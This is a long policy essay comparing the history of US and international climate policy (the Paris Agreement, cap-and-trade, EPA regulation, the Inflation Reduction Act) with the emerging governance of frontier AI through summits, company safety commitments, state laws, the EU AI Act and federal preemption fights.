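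In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a deal "with legal force" by 2015, to take effect from 2020. It would apply to all countries, ending the arrangement in which only rich ones had obligations. The wording left open whether the emission targets themselves would be binding, which allowed China, India and the United States to accept it. At a later conference, governments decided that each country would submit its own target before the final meeting. In November 2014 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced their targets together, and more than 180 countries had submitted one by the time the Paris summit opened.

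The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it binds countries mainly to a procedure. Each must submit a pledge every five years, report its progress and accept a review by experts. Each new pledge should go further than the last, and every five years governments assess their combined progress. No country has to meet its pledge, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. The agreement set a stricter goal than Copenhagen had, to keep warming well below 2°C and try to stop it at 1.5°C. The Copenhagen Accord had promised, as a concession to small island states, that governments would consider the lower figure by 2015.

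The US Senate influenced this design without voting on it. In the last hours of the Paris summit, American lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt targets for their whole economies. That binding duty would probably have required the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which Obama had no chance of getting. The delegates changed the word to "should", and Obama joined the agreement on his own authority.

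Bodansky wrote that the accord might prove "the high-water mark of the climate change regime for some time". The Paris Agreement went further less than six years later, so he was too pessimistic about the law and the overall goal. He was closer to right about what countries would accept for themselves, since no later agreement has bound China, India or the United States to a limit on its emissions.

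### A workable system or a lower bar

On one reading of this history, Copenhagen founded a system that works, because pledge and review brought in nearly every country, whereas Kyoto had bound a shrinking share of the world's emissions. On the other, governments stopped trying to make one another do more and began pledging what they would have done anyway.

The best evidence comes from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which estimates each year how much the world will warm by 2100 if countries meet their pledges, and how much if they only continue current policies. The first two rows below are from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), and the third is from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

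| Year of report | Pledges met in full | Current policies only |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Projected warming was 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. It has fallen by about half a degree in about ten years, which is a real improvement. Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

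These changes are harder to credit to Paris. Solar and wind power became much cheaper over the same period, and countries would have built a good deal of both without a treaty. Some of the improvement between 2024 and 2025 came from changes in UNEP's methods. The pledge figure for 2026 is higher partly because of the US withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions.

The narrow gap between the last two columns is also less reassuring than it looks, because both projections are well above 2°C. In 2026, meeting every pledge would have prevented only 0.2°C of warming beyond what existing policies would prevent, which suggests that many of the pledges require little. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) points out that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their targets, and that those on course have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver.

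The United States met the emissions target it pledged at Copenhagen, even though Congress never passed the law the pledge depended on. The pledge had very little to do with the reductions. Emissions in 2019 were about 13% below the 2005 level, mainly because power companies had replaced coal with cheaper natural gas, and the pandemic then reduced them to about 21% below in 2020.

Governments designed the five-year cycle to correct weak pledges, but so far it has not done so. Inger Andersen, UNEP's director, said in Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that countries had three chances to deliver on Paris and missed the target each time. According to Carbon Brief's account of the 2026 report, current pledges would reduce global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, while keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would take a 45% cut. Developed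 countries did somewhat better on their finance promise, reaching $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late by the OECD's count.

The sceptical reading is mostly right about emission targets. But sceptics often compare Paris with a binding treaty that nobody could have obtained in 2009, and binding targets had not worked especially well either. Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in December 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and faced no penalty. Paris kept almost every large emitter reporting its emissions and submitting a new plan every five years, so anyone can calculate how far short the plans fall. That is useful, though much less useful than a treaty that made countries reduce their emissions would be.

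Delay was probably the greater harm. The new agreement was to take effect from 2020, so between the end of Kyoto's first commitment period and 2020, most of the world's emissions were covered only by the voluntary Copenhagen and Cancún pledges. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, at least temporarily.

### The American exits

Obama joined the Paris Agreement without needing Senate approval, so a later president could also withdraw on his own authority. Trump announced a withdrawal in June 2017. The agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years and required a further year's wait, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect after only a year.

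The second departure may last longer. The United States has also notified the UN that it will leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count.

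No other large emitter has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. UNEP estimated that the withdrawal adds about 0.1°C to the warming projected from countries' pledges. In 2025 US emissions rose by 133 million tons, far more than any other country's, while the other large economies cut their emissions or at least slowed emissions growth (Borenstein 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground*). An agreement that requires little of its members is easier to keep together when one leaves, but it also has no means of penalizing the country that left.

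### From Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summits have had no single collapse like Copenhagen's, because the governments that first met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 were not trying to write a treaty. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier AI risks. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The third, in Paris in February 2025, had a much wider agenda that included AI's energy use and its support for less common languages. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) describes the mood there as distinctly hostile to regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, even though it was weak.

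The 2009 Copenhagen accord had the support of the largest emitters, but a few countries with very small emissions kept it from becoming an official decision. The Paris statement on AI was almost the reverse. It had dozens of signatories, but they did not include the United States, which has most of the leading developers. The accord could later grow into a treaty because it covered most emissions. Without the United States, the Paris statement covers much less of frontier AI, however many others sign it.

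India held the fourth summit in February 2026. The United States did endorse the summit's declaration, which contained no binding commitments. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), and wants to emphasise participation by developing countries.

The UN has started its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. La Télé reported participants from more than 170 countries. A UN panel of 40 scientists presented a preliminary report there and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The General Assembly had appointed the panel over American objections. The meeting ended with general calls for inclusive and collaborative governance,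 according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). A second session is due in 2027.

Perlo notes that it took 21 COPs to reach a climate agreement, and that its main targets are not binding. He argues that AI is developing too fast for these meetings to take that long, so governments should start discussing binding, enforceable rules now and draft text they can use when the risks become concrete. Having a draft ready is sensible, but his own account of Kyoto is a reason not to rely on a binding agreement, because he blames the protocol's failure partly on negotiators who ignored what the US Senate would ratify. A treaty on frontier AI would need 67 votes in the Senate, where the carbon cap could not get 60.

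### What survived from the first summits

Several efforts that governments and companies began at Bletchley and Seoul have outlasted the political interest that produced them. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. In 2025, both governments dropped "safety" from the names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They still test models, with more emphasis on national security. This is roughly what Downs predicted for agencies created during a period of alarm.

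The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, also continues. The first full edition, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report does for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate, but there is less expert agreement to report. Perlo notes that, according to the report, some experts expect grave risks within a few years and others think they are decades away. The UN panel now covers many of the same topics, so governments could cite whichever of the two suits them.

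The company commitments from Seoul come closest to pledge and review. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to state which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its own limits. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By the end of 2025, about twelve had published a framework, according to the nonprofit evaluator METR.

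Under the Seoul commitments, as in the Copenhagen Accord, each participant sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, but the review is much weaker. No official body compares the companies' frameworks on a fixed schedule, and no rule requires a new framework to be at least as strict as the last. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme since 2025 in which developers answer a common set of questions, and the White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside evaluators at six American companies. Neither is a regular international review of whether companies kept their Seoul commitments.

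AI also lacks anything like UNEP's annual calculation. Climate pledges are in tons or can be converted to tons, so UNEP can add them up and compare the total with what the 1.5°C goal requires. Nobody can add up twenty safety frameworks and say how much risk remains. Pledge and review has had a limited effect on climate even with that calculation, and without it a weak pledge is much harder to expose.

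Governments could still copy the parts that don't depend on measuring total risk. At Geneva in June 2027, they could ask every frontier developer to report in the same format by a fixed date and have the safety institutes publish which promises each developer had kept. Chinese developers would have to take part too. There is a small precedent, since at least one, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments.

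## Courts, agencies, states and foreign governments as other routes

When the Senate gave up on a carbon cap in July 2010, the Obama administration could already limit greenhouse gases under the 1970 Clean Air Act. Ten north-eastern states were running a carbon market for power plants, California was preparing a larger one, and the European Union had started its own in 2005. American climate policy depended mainly on routes like these for the next twelve years. Opponents challenged most of them in court, in legislatures or at the ballot box, and some did not survive.

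Advocates of rules on frontier AI have also had to look beyond Congress. Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the EU can now enforce its own. The federal government has repeatedly tried to stop the states.

### How the EPA got its authority

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that it judges likely to endanger public health or welfare. In 1999 environmental organisations petitioned the agency to set such standards for greenhouse gases. The EPA refused in 2003, under President George W. Bush, saying that the Act gave it no power to regulate these gases and that it would not do so even if it could. Massachusetts and eleven other states sued.

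In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four in April 2007. The majority first had to decide whether the state could sue, since American cars produce only a small share of the world's emissions. It found that Massachusetts could, because the state was losing coastline to rising seas and cutting some of the emissions would reduce the harm even if it could not prevent it. It then held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The court did not order the EPA to limit emissions, but the agency had to decide whether the gases were dangerous and could decline to do so only for reasons found in the Act.

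A reluctant government could still delay that decision. In December 2007 EPA officials emailed a draft finding to the White House, where staff declined to open it. Obama's EPA proposed a finding in April 2009, received about 380,000 public comments, and issued the final version on 7 December, the day the Copenhagen summit opened. This endangerment finding concluded that six greenhouse gases together endanger public health and welfare, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. Once the EPA had made the finding, the Act required it to set vehicle standards.

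Some supporters of Waxman-Markey hoped that the threat of EPA rules would make senators prefer a law, but it did not win them the 60 votes they needed. The EPA kept its authority to regulate greenhouse gases, however, because in June 2010 the Senate voted 53 to 47 against an attempt by Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska to cancel the agency's endangerment finding.

The first standards covered cars of model years 2012 to 2016 and required the equivalent of an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. A second set, issued in 2012, aimed for the equivalent of 54.5 by 2025. The car companies accepted both. General Motors and Chrysler were depending on federal money when the first deal was made in May 2009. California had written its own standards, which more than a dozen states planned to adopt, and the companies preferred a single national rule. California agreed to treat cars that met the federal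 standard as meeting its own. Later presidents loosened and tightened the standards in turn, until the EPA repealed the finding itself in February 2026.

### The Clean Power Plan

In his second term, Obama turned to regulating power plants, which produced nearly a third of US greenhouse gas emissions. His adviser John Podesta, quoted by Reilly and Bogardus, said the administration had sought one big legislative fix in its first term and then concentrated on coordinating the agencies. In August 2015 the EPA completed the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030.

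The agency based each state's target on three measures: running coal plants more efficiently, using gas plants more and coal plants less, and building more wind and solar power. States could choose how to comply and could let plants trade allowances. Markey exaggerated when he said the plan drew largely on his bill, because the plan covered only one industry and relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. His claim that the alliances from 2009 were still there when Obama needed them is more convincing.

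The Clean Power Plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the court ruled 6–3 that the Environmental Protection Agency could not base emissions limits on power companies switching from coal to other sources. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. He added that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a programme of this kind, citing Waxman-Markey as one example.

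The bill's defeat therefore did some legal damage twelve years later. A failed bill is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1970, especially one that passed one chamber and lacked the supermajority it needed in the other. But a movement that loses a prominent fight in Congress should expect its opponents to cite the loss in court.

Power companies met the Clean Power Plan's 2030 target by 2019, although the plan never took effect. Its opponents had warned of ruinous costs, so they seem to have been wrong about how hard the target was to meet. The target the EPA set also turned out to require very little.

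### Stimulus money and carbon markets

Obama's largest spending on clean energy came before the House voted on the cap. The stimulus law of February 2009 contained about $90 billion for clean energy, including home insulation, power lines, railways and battery factories. It also paid cash grants to wind and solar developers, because the financial crisis had left few of the banks that used to buy their tax credits with profits to set the credits against. No Senate Democrat voted against the law, and three Republicans supported it. Senators from coal states could vote for clean energy spending much more easily than for a charge on emissions. But the money was temporary, and when the solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, Republicans cited its failure in opposing later subsidies.

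The north-eastern states' market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, began in January 2009. It covers only power plants, and the states auction most of the allowances. They set the first cap at 188 million tons a year, far more than the plants were emitting once the recession and cheap gas had reduced demand for coal power. Allowances sold for about $2. In 2014 the states cut the cap to 91 million tons, low enough to constrain emissions. States can also leave the market, as New Jersey did at the end of 2011 before returning in 2020. Pennsylvania, a much bigger producer of coal and gas power, adopted the rules in 2022, but lawsuits kept it from taking part, and it withdrew in 2025.

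A 2006 California law required the state to cut emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. In November 2010, when the state's unemployment rate was about 12%, oil refiners backed a ballot measure to suspend the law until unemployment fell to 5.5% and stayed there for a year. More than 60% of voters rejected the measure, on the same day that Democrats lost the US House. The result is evidence that the recession had not made carbon limits unacceptable to voters everywhere. However, California is a Democratic state, and the measure's opponents raised about three times as much money as its supporters.

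California's carbon market started charging for emissions in 2013 and now covers most of the state's economy, including petrol. The state reached its 2020 emissions target four years early. In 2017 legislators extended the market to 2030, with some Republican votes, and in September 2025 they extended it again, to 2045.

The EU's market is older and larger, although European governments were sceptical of emissions trading when the United States pressed for it during the Kyoto talks. The EU also issued too many allowances at first. The price fell to almost nothing in 2007 and stayed below €10 for much of the following decade, until governments began withdrawing surplus allowances. It briefly passed €100 in 2023. By 2024 the power plants and factories in the market were emitting about half as much as in 2005, although subsidies for renewable power and the decline of some heavy industry account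 for part of the drop.

Foreign rules can also reach American companies, but Congress can resist them. In 2012 the EU tried to charge airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe. The Senate, which had failed to agree on a climate bill, unanimously passed a measure that let the government bar American airlines from paying. The EU then exempted most long-distance flights.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* reports that about a quarter of the world's emissions now fall under some trading system, but steep cuts have not followed. It argues that the acid rain program was an unusually easy case because it covered a small number of closely regulated plants that could install an existing device, the smokestack scrubber. A carbon price does less where people have no affordable alternative to switch to. On this view, carbon markets work best as a backstop to regulation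 and subsidies. If that is right, the people who built their whole strategy around a national cap in 2009 expected too much of it, and the combination of smaller policies that followed was a better substitute than it seemed.

### US emissions without the bill

Waxman-Markey would have cut covered emissions to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020. US emissions that year were about 21% below the 2005 level, so the country appears to have beaten the target without the law. The table gives a rough breakdown of that fall.

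| Cause | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gas replacing coal in power plants | 7 |
| More wind, solar and other carbon-free electricity | 4 |
| Everything else up to 2019 | 2 |
| Change in 2020, mainly the pandemic | 8 |
| Total | 21 |

The first three rows add up to the 13-point fall by 2019. Power plants emitted about 800 million tons less that year than in 2005, which is about 11 of the 13 points. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, attributes roughly three fifths of the power sector's savings to gas and two fifths to carbon-free sources. The share for gas is probably too high, because wells and pipelines leak methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and official statistics seem to undercount the leaks.

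Policy has no row of its own because it affected the other rows. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that about half the growth in renewable power since 2000 was associated with state laws that require utilities to buy it, and most developers also received federal tax credits. An EPA rule on mercury led some power companies to close old coal plants earlier. Vehicle standards saved fuel, though Americans also drove more. Gas became cheap mainly because of new drilling methods. Perhaps four or five of the 13 points depended heavily on policy, but nobody can precisely separate the effects of policy from those of other causes.

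Most of the pandemic's reduction in emissions was temporary. Emissions rose about 6% in 2021, and by 2023 they were again about 17% below the 2005 level. Without the pandemic, the country would probably have missed the 2020 target by three or four percentage points and reached it a few years late.

This does not show that losing the bill made little difference. Cheap gas would also have arrived under a cap. It would have lowered the price of allowances, and firms could have saved unused allowances for later years. The cap would have kept falling, to about 27% below the 2005 level in 2024 and 42% below it in 2030. Actual emissions in 2024 were about 20% below the 2005 level. Offsets would have let firms exceed the cap, so the real gap is smaller than seven points. But most of the harm from losing the bill comes after 2020, and it grows every year that emissions fail to follow the schedule.

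The bill would also have shut down some of the alternatives, by suspending state cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 and barring the EPA from setting Clean Air Act standards for greenhouse gases at most of the plants under the cap. If it had passed and a later Congress had repealed it, the US could have been left with less climate policy than it actually had. Supporters of a federal AI law now face the same kind of bargain, in which they would give up some of the alternatives in exchange for the law.

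### State and European rules on frontier AI

No federal statute gives an agency authority over AI models like the authority the Clean Air Act gave the EPA over pollutants, so the executive branch has had to rely on other powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock, who studies AI law, calls the legal basis potentially questionable and notes that the company got no due process. After *West Virginia v. EPA*, a company that challenged such a decision would have a fair chance in court.

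The states have been more active. California's SB 53 already required developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill New York's legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and a 2026 amendment removed the ban.

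Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual audits by independent firms from 2028. The three laws' disclosure rules are otherwise nearly identical, as Bullock notes, so a framework written for California will largely satisfy the other two. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to.

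The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American companies that sell in Europe, to test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

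A few days earlier, an amendment had postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Those duties will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is a partial retreat, but it did not change the rules for frontier models. The frontier rules are easier to keep in place because they affect a handful of large companies, most of them foreign, whereas the high-risk duties affect thousands of European businesses.

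### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal statute can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with an existing federal one or with the Constitution. The president cannot cancel a state law by order.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Senate Republicans made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money so that it would comply with the Byrd rule's limits on reconciliation bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter version and then rejected it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters such as Ted Cruz also voted to remove the ban once they had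 clearly lost.

By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They considered adding it to the annual defense bill but left it out. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), in which she complained of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes.

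The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force cannot change what a company must do until it wins a case. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, contrasts this with federal preemption of state airline rules, which Congress wrote into a statute. The government's first target seems to have been Colorado, whose law against discrimination by AI systems was the only state law that Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

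Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that it removed important safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI sued, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), so the change was not due to the federal government alone.

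The Federal Trade Commission joined in on 1 July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group replied that the commission has no authority to preempt anything. Broadband Breakfast observed at the end of November that the administration's main attempts at preemption over the past year had been an order, a framework and a proposed statement, and that none of these was a statute.

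### From a broad ban to a federal floor

Congress has moved towards offering federal AI safety rules in return for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum.

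Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal plan for frontier AI so far but still opposed passing it as written. Courts tend to judge preemption clauses like the draft's by what a state law does, not how it is worded. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. Similarly, courts could strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worried most about laws that states had not yet written. The existing laws were meant as a first step, and a three-year ban would have blocked the next steps from 2027 to 2029, when the risks are likely to be greater.

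The sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the Frontier Act in July. The narrower version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas, all of which the bill regulates: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It preserves laws that protect minors and rules for businesses that use AI. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

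On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the midterms, Trahan proposed a further change called "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

This sequence is evidence against part of Leicht's advice in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written well before the election. He urged safety advocates to accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for a narrow, strong federal law on frontier models. He thought their position would only get worse, because voters cared more about jobs and children, and industry-funded super PACs could defeat any safety clause that lacked popular support. By waiting, advocates got a bill with much narrower preemption. But they did not get a law, and Leicht had warned that a partisan bill would not pass the Senate. He may still be right that the best chance of a deal came before the midterms.

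### How far the state rules reach

States can do more about frontier AI than they could about the climate. California's carbon market cannot limit emissions from a coal plant in Ohio. But most of the leading American AI developers are based in California, so the state can require disclosure from most of the American industry, and anyone can read the safety frameworks that companies publish there.

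States find it harder to make the disclosure informative. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that Bullock describes as bare and general, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, the company being audited will choose and pay its auditor, and the law sets only vague standards for the work, so auditors could compete for business by being lenient. New York's financial regulator can write some detailed rules, but it has little experience with AI and may face constitutional limits when it regulates companies in California. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to write and enforce technical rules for an industry like AI.

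The bill's supporters have tried to use those powers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Frontier Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place heavier duties on larger companies. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a federally licensed outside verifier with access to their records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with a right to challenge it in court. None of the three state laws has comparable provisions.

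The federal version also has weaknesses. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its remaining risk, so a company could defend almost any risk by predicting large enough benefits. The emergency power would belong to the Commerce Secretary, and Bullock concedes that the current one, Howard Lutnick, has shown little interest in AI safety. Bullock still thinks the law would be worth having for a later official who wanted to use it.

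State laws can probably replace the disclosure requirements of a federal law, but not its detailed technical rules or its power to stop a dangerous model. The EU can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it has much less control over how an American company uses a model internally. If the main danger comes from models that developers use internally before release, both routes leave much of it unaddressed.

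State laws may matter more as a reason for companies to accept a federal one. Some of the June draft's disclosure rules were taken almost word for word from SB 53. The car companies accepted national standards in 2009 partly to avoid a separate Californian system, and AI developers also say they want a single set of rules. But California gave the car companies a single standard by accepting the federal one as enough. Trahan's floor would let every state keep adding stricter rules, so developers would have less reason to support the bill. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter, since a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but exempt more companies from making them.

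## How climate legislation returned in 2022 in a different form

In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. In 2010 they had held 59 Senate seats but could not bring a carbon cap to a vote. The 2022 law paid companies and households to use clean energy and did not include a cap. It went through reconciliation, so it could pass without Republican votes, and no Republican voted for it.

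### From charging for carbon to paying for clean energy

Subsidies could achieve much more in 2022 than in 2009 because clean energy had become far cheaper. Between 2010 and 2021, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 88% worldwide and that of onshore wind by 68%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that battery packs had become 89% cheaper. A solar plant that would once have needed a subsidy for most of its cost now needed only a small one to be cheaper than a gas plant. Congress deserves limited credit for this, since German subsidies created much of the early demand for solar panels and Chinese factories learned to make them cheaply.

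A subsidy also differs from a charge in that it makes clean power cheaper rather than making polluting power more expensive. Suppose that a megawatt-hour of electricity costs $30 from coal, $35 from gas and $45 from wind, and that coal emits one ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas 0.4 tons. If a cap raises the price of allowances to $30 a ton, coal power costs $60, gas $47 and wind still $45. If the government instead pays wind farms $26 per megawatt-hour, wind costs $19, while coal stays at $30 and gas at $35.

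Wind is the cheapest source under both a cap and a subsidy. But on a still day, a utility that has to buy allowances burns gas, while a utility in the subsidy system burns coal. The cap also makes electricity more expensive, so people use less of it, whereas the subsidy makes it cheaper and taxpayers cover the difference. Economists generally prefer the cap for these reasons. Politicians tend to prefer the subsidy, since voters notice their electricity bills.

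Congress had used such subsidies for decades. It created a tax credit for wind power in 1992, and in December 2015 a Republican Congress extended the wind and solar credits as part of a deal that ended the ban on crude oil exports.

After 2010, many climate activists stopped helping to design emissions markets and turned to fighting particular projects. In 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people at protests outside the White House against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. In November 2018 the Sunrise Movement, a youth group founded the year before, occupied Nancy Pelosi's office to demand a "Green New Deal", a plan for public investment and jobs. Edward Markey, by then a senator, introduced the resolution for it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In 2020 Joe Biden's campaign took advice from Sunrise's director and promised $2 trillion for clean energy and infrastructure.

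These movements helped make climate a priority for Democrats. They did little to win over Republicans, but the subsidies passed through reconciliation, which didn't require Republican votes.

### How the law reached 50 votes

Democrats got their 50th senator on 5 January 2021, when they won two runoff elections in Georgia, one of them by about 55,000 votes. With the vice president breaking ties, they could pass a reconciliation bill if all 50 agreed. In 2009 more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted against using this procedure for climate legislation. Republicans had since won many of the seats that made the party cautious then, in states such as North Dakota, Arkansas, Louisiana and Indiana, which left the Democrats with a smaller but more united group in the Senate.

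The main exception was Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. He had won his seat in November 2010 after running an advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill.

Biden's advisers first wanted to require utilities to use more clean power. A plain requirement would probably have broken the Byrd rule, so Democrats replaced it with payments and penalties. The federal government would have paid utilities that increased their share of clean electricity by four percentage points a year and charged the others a penalty. Manchin rejected the plan in October 2021, saying it would pay companies for what they were already doing. Some senators discussed a carbon price that autumn, but it conflicted with Biden's promise not to raise taxes on anyone earning under $400,000.

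In November 2021, the House passed a much larger bill, with about $555 billion for climate. A month later, Manchin said on television that he could not vote for it. He and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, kept negotiating in private. In mid-July 2022, with inflation above 9%, Manchin seemed to end the talks again, but on 27 July they announced a deal.

Manchin got a bill that was called the Inflation Reduction Act, reduced the deficit, and included guarantees for the oil and gas industry. For ten years, the government could not lease sites for offshore wind unless it had offered at least 60 million acres of seabed for oil and gas during the previous year. Schumer also promised him a vote on faster permits for energy projects, including a gas pipeline in West Virginia. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, the last Democrat to agree, got Schumer to remove a tax increase on investment managers. The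 Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 50 on 7 August, the House followed by 220 to 207, and Biden signed it on 16 August.

Two senators and their staff settled the final terms of the 2022 law in secret, although Skocpol had doubted that reformers could succeed with another bargain among insiders. Unlike in 2009–2010, all the insiders whose support was needed belonged to one party.

### What the law did

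Senate Democrats put the energy and climate provisions at $369 billion over ten years. Official budget estimates were about $390 billion, including about $270 billion for tax credits. The money came mainly from a 15% minimum tax on very profitable companies, stricter tax enforcement and lower payments for prescription drugs.

The main credits were these:

- **Clean electricity:** about 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for a plant's first ten years, or 30% of the cost of building it. Developers who did not meet standards for wages and apprenticeships got only a fifth as much.
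- **Electric cars:** up to $7,500 for a new car assembled in North America, with further conditions on the battery and the buyer's income.
- **Factories:** payments for each battery, solar panel or wind turbine part made in the United States.
- **Carbon capture:** up to $85 for each ton of carbon dioxide that a plant captured and stored underground.
- **Homes:** 30% of the cost of rooftop solar panels, and up to $2,000 for a heat pump.

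The law did include one direct charge on emissions, a fee on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities.

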